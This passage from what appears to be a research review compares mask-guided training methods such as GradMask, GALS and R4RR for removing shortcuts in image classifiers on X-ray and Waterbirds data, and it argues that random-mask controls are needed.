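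The table gives ten-run averages of the area under the ROC curve (AUC) and of the overlap (IoU) between the box and two kinds of map. The occlusion map shows how the output changes when each part of the image is blanked out.

| Training | AUC | IoU, input gradient | IoU, occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| On shuffled images only | 0.56 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| ActDiff | 0.68 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
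| Adversarial | 0.62 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| GradMask | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| Penalty from Ross and colleagues | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.08 |

ActDiff had the best AUC, although its maps overlapped the boxes less than the ordinary network's did. GradMask had the best input gradient maps, but its AUC was no better than chance. The ordinary network's AUC was 0.20, which means it usually gave healthy patients the higher scores, as it would if it followed the view. GradMask's result therefore still suggests a large change in behaviour. It may have weakened the shortcut without teaching the network to recognise pneumonia. GradMask improved the gradient map, which resembles what it penalises, but not the occlusion map.

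In the second medical task, detecting an enlarged heart when the diagnosis was correlated with the hospital, maps and accuracy sometimes improved together. ActDiff raised the AUC from 0.70 to 0.73 and GradMask to 0.74, and both improved the maps. Training on shuffled images raised the AUC to 0.77 with no overall improvement in the maps. The penalty from Ross and colleagues lowered the AUC to 0.57. Viviano and colleagues searched penalty weights only up to 10, far below the 1,000 that Ross and colleagues usually used, although the best value depends on the network and the data.

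On synthetic images with a marker in one corner, by contrast, better maps clearly went with better accuracy, probably because the marker had its own location. A hospital or camera position can affect the whole X-ray, including the part inside the mask. Viviano and colleagues acknowledge that none of these methods is guaranteed to remove a shortcut inside the mask, and they caution that their datasets were small and the shifts large. Their results indicate that saliency maps are a poor diagnostic for shortcuts inside the mask, but are weaker evidence about shortcuts that a mask can separate.

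The methods could also hurt performance when there was no shortcut to remove. On X-rays without the planted correlations, ActDiff lowered the AUC from 0.93 to 0.63 for enlarged hearts and from 0.76 to 0.60 for pneumonia.

### Equal Pointing Game scores on Waterbirds

Waterbirds has a shortcut that a mask can separate, but a better Pointing Game score still doesn't guarantee better accuracy there. Yang scored eight methods, including these six, on Waterbirds-100%:

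| Method | Pointing Game | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 46.5% | 40.3% |
| Weighting by class size | 59.3% | 32.9% |
| GALS | 59.3% | 57.2% |
| AFR | 61.6% | 38.4% |
| ABN | 6.5% | 34.6% |
| R4RR | 74.7% | 84.8% |

Class weighting and GALS tie in the Pointing Game, but their worst-group accuracies differ by 24 points, much more than the variation between runs. AFR points at the bird slightly more often than GALS, but its worst-group accuracy is 19 points lower. On Waterbirds-95%, AFR has the best worst-group accuracy (90.4%) and a Pointing Game score of 63.9%. R4RR has a higher Pointing Game score (76.6%) but lower worst-group accuracy (87.1%).

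R4RR scores best on both measures on Waterbirds-100%. The correlation between the two measures is about 0.59 across all eight methods, but it falls to about 0.32 without R4RR. Eight methods are too few to estimate the correlation well.

The Pointing Game scores also favour R4RR, but Yang took the peaks from class activation maps, which R4RR trains directly, and used RISE only for example pictures. GALS penalises input gradients, but Petryk and colleagues had scored it with RISE, so its improvement of 12.8 points on Waterbirds-100% is better evidence that a correction carries over to another kind of explanation. Scoring R4RR with RISE would show how much of its advantage carries over too. R4RR's worst-group accuracy doesn't depend on any map, so it is much stronger evidence than the Pointing Game scores that the model's decisions changed.

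### What fully random maps would add

Yang's test with damaged maps comes closest to a wrong-mask control for R4RR. Inverting 15% of the training maps hardly changed worst-group accuracy on either version of Waterbirds or on Decoy MNIST.

However, the other 85% of the maps were still intact, so most of the training signal still pointed at the bird. The test shows that R4RR still works when some maps are bad, but it can't show that good maps are necessary. Making all the maps random would test that. If accuracy fell to about 40%, the content of the maps would be responsible for the gain, whereas if it stayed near 85%, the gain would have to come from the schedule or some general effect of the loss.

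The choice of random map also matters, because shuffling the maps between images would preserve the usual size and position of the birds. If most birds are near the centre, the shuffled maps would often mark the right area. A uniform map would remove that clue while keeping the loss and the schedule. Comparing shuffled maps with uniform ones would show how much the network gains from information about where birds usually are, and comparing shuffled maps with correct ones would show how much it gains from the location of each bird.

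*Regularization Through Reasoning* (2025) found that the type of control matters in a different setting, where language models learn to classify conversations from written explanations as well as labels. Most kinds of randomised explanation still beat training without explanations, but random dictionary words did about the same or slightly worse on several datasets. A study with only one random control could therefore have concluded either that randomised explanations help or that they don't.

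### Why perfect correlation is a useful test

The best positive evidence comes from Waterbirds-100%, where bird and background predict the training labels equally well, so there is no obvious reason why ordinary regularisation would favour the bird. In VQA-CPv2, by contrast, almost anything that weakens the model's memory of common answers can help.

Weakening the background's influence could still raise worst-group accuracy towards 50%, the score expected from random guessing, so GALS's 57.2% is less impressive than its improvement over ordinary training suggests. However, GALS averaged 79.9% over the four groups, so it must have averaged at least 59.8% over the two mismatched groups, even if it classified every matched image correctly. Each answer on a mismatched image agrees with either the bird or the background, so GALS's answers agreed with the bird more often than not. R4RR's answers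 agreed with the bird on at least 84.8% of each mismatched group, which random guessing couldn't achieve.

Tuning on mismatched validation images doesn't seem to explain the gain either. Yang tuned every method on the same images, but class weighting, ABN and AFR all stayed below 40% on their worst group. R4RR has additional settings, such as the weight and starting time of the alignment loss, so the other methods are an imperfect control. The pretrained network may also have contributed, because it had already learned to recognise birds from ImageNet. A penalty that limited how far training changed the network's features might lead it to rely on the bird regardless of what the maps marked.

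The prompt-switching experiment by Petryk and colleagues makes that less likely to be the full explanation, since changing the phrases shifted the classifier towards the background. Given this result and the size of R4RR's gain, correct maps can probably change a decision rule when the shortcut occupies its own pixels. No one has measured how much of the gain depends on the maps.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

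Newer studies mostly confirm that masks can help, but they rarely include random masks as a control. *From Attribution to Action* (2025) trained image classifiers with and without guidance from masks. Masks from Segment Anything gave better results than no guidance, and masks that the system learned for the task gave the best results. Removing the guidance also removes its regularising effect, so this comparison can't separate that effect from the benefit of where the masks direct attention.

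*Where Not to Learn* (2026) reports that image classifiers and agents that operate a graphical interface can give correct outputs even when their attributions fall outside the expected regions. Its training method looks for a compact region that preserves the prediction when the rest of the input is masked, so the explanation is tied to the effect of an intervention. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) builds on VisFIS and addresses the difference between plausible explanations and changed behaviour.

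The recent medical evidence comes from the knee and skin experiments in *LVLM-Aided Alignment of Task-Specific Vision Models*, which changed how often the shortcut appeared with each diagnosis. Worst-group accuracy rose significantly on both datasets over seven runs. But the experiments had no random-mask control, and results still improved with a critic whose verdicts on the knee dataset were right only 42% of the time.

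A network that diagnosed arthritis more often could also produce these averages. On the knees, worst-group accuracy rose by about 16 points, while the average over the four groups stayed roughly the same. If the same group was worst before and after, average accuracy on the other three must have fallen. Accuracy would fall on healthy knees with tags if the network stopped using the tag, but it would also fall on healthy knees, tagged or not, if the network diagnosed arthritis more often. The researchers added the tags digitally, so they could have tested each knee with and without one and counted how many diagnoses changed.

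The table compares how far each study meets the three requirements.

| Study | Shortcut changed in the test | Random or wrong masks | Maps from an unconstrained method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shrestha and colleagues | yes | yes | no |
| Ying and colleagues | yes | yes | unclear |
| Viviano and colleagues | yes | no | yes |
| Petryk and colleagues | yes | no | yes |
| Yang | yes | 15% of maps | no |
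| *LVLM-Aided Alignment of Task-Specific Vision Models* | yes | no | on digits only |

*A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* compared six correction methods and met all three conditions on digits, but it used exact masks. A similar experiment is missing for masks derived from language, though it would be fairly easy to run. Someone could rerun GALS or R4RR on Waterbirds-100% with shuffled and even maps, give each version the same number of tuning trials, and score the results with RISE and with birds pasted onto both backgrounds.
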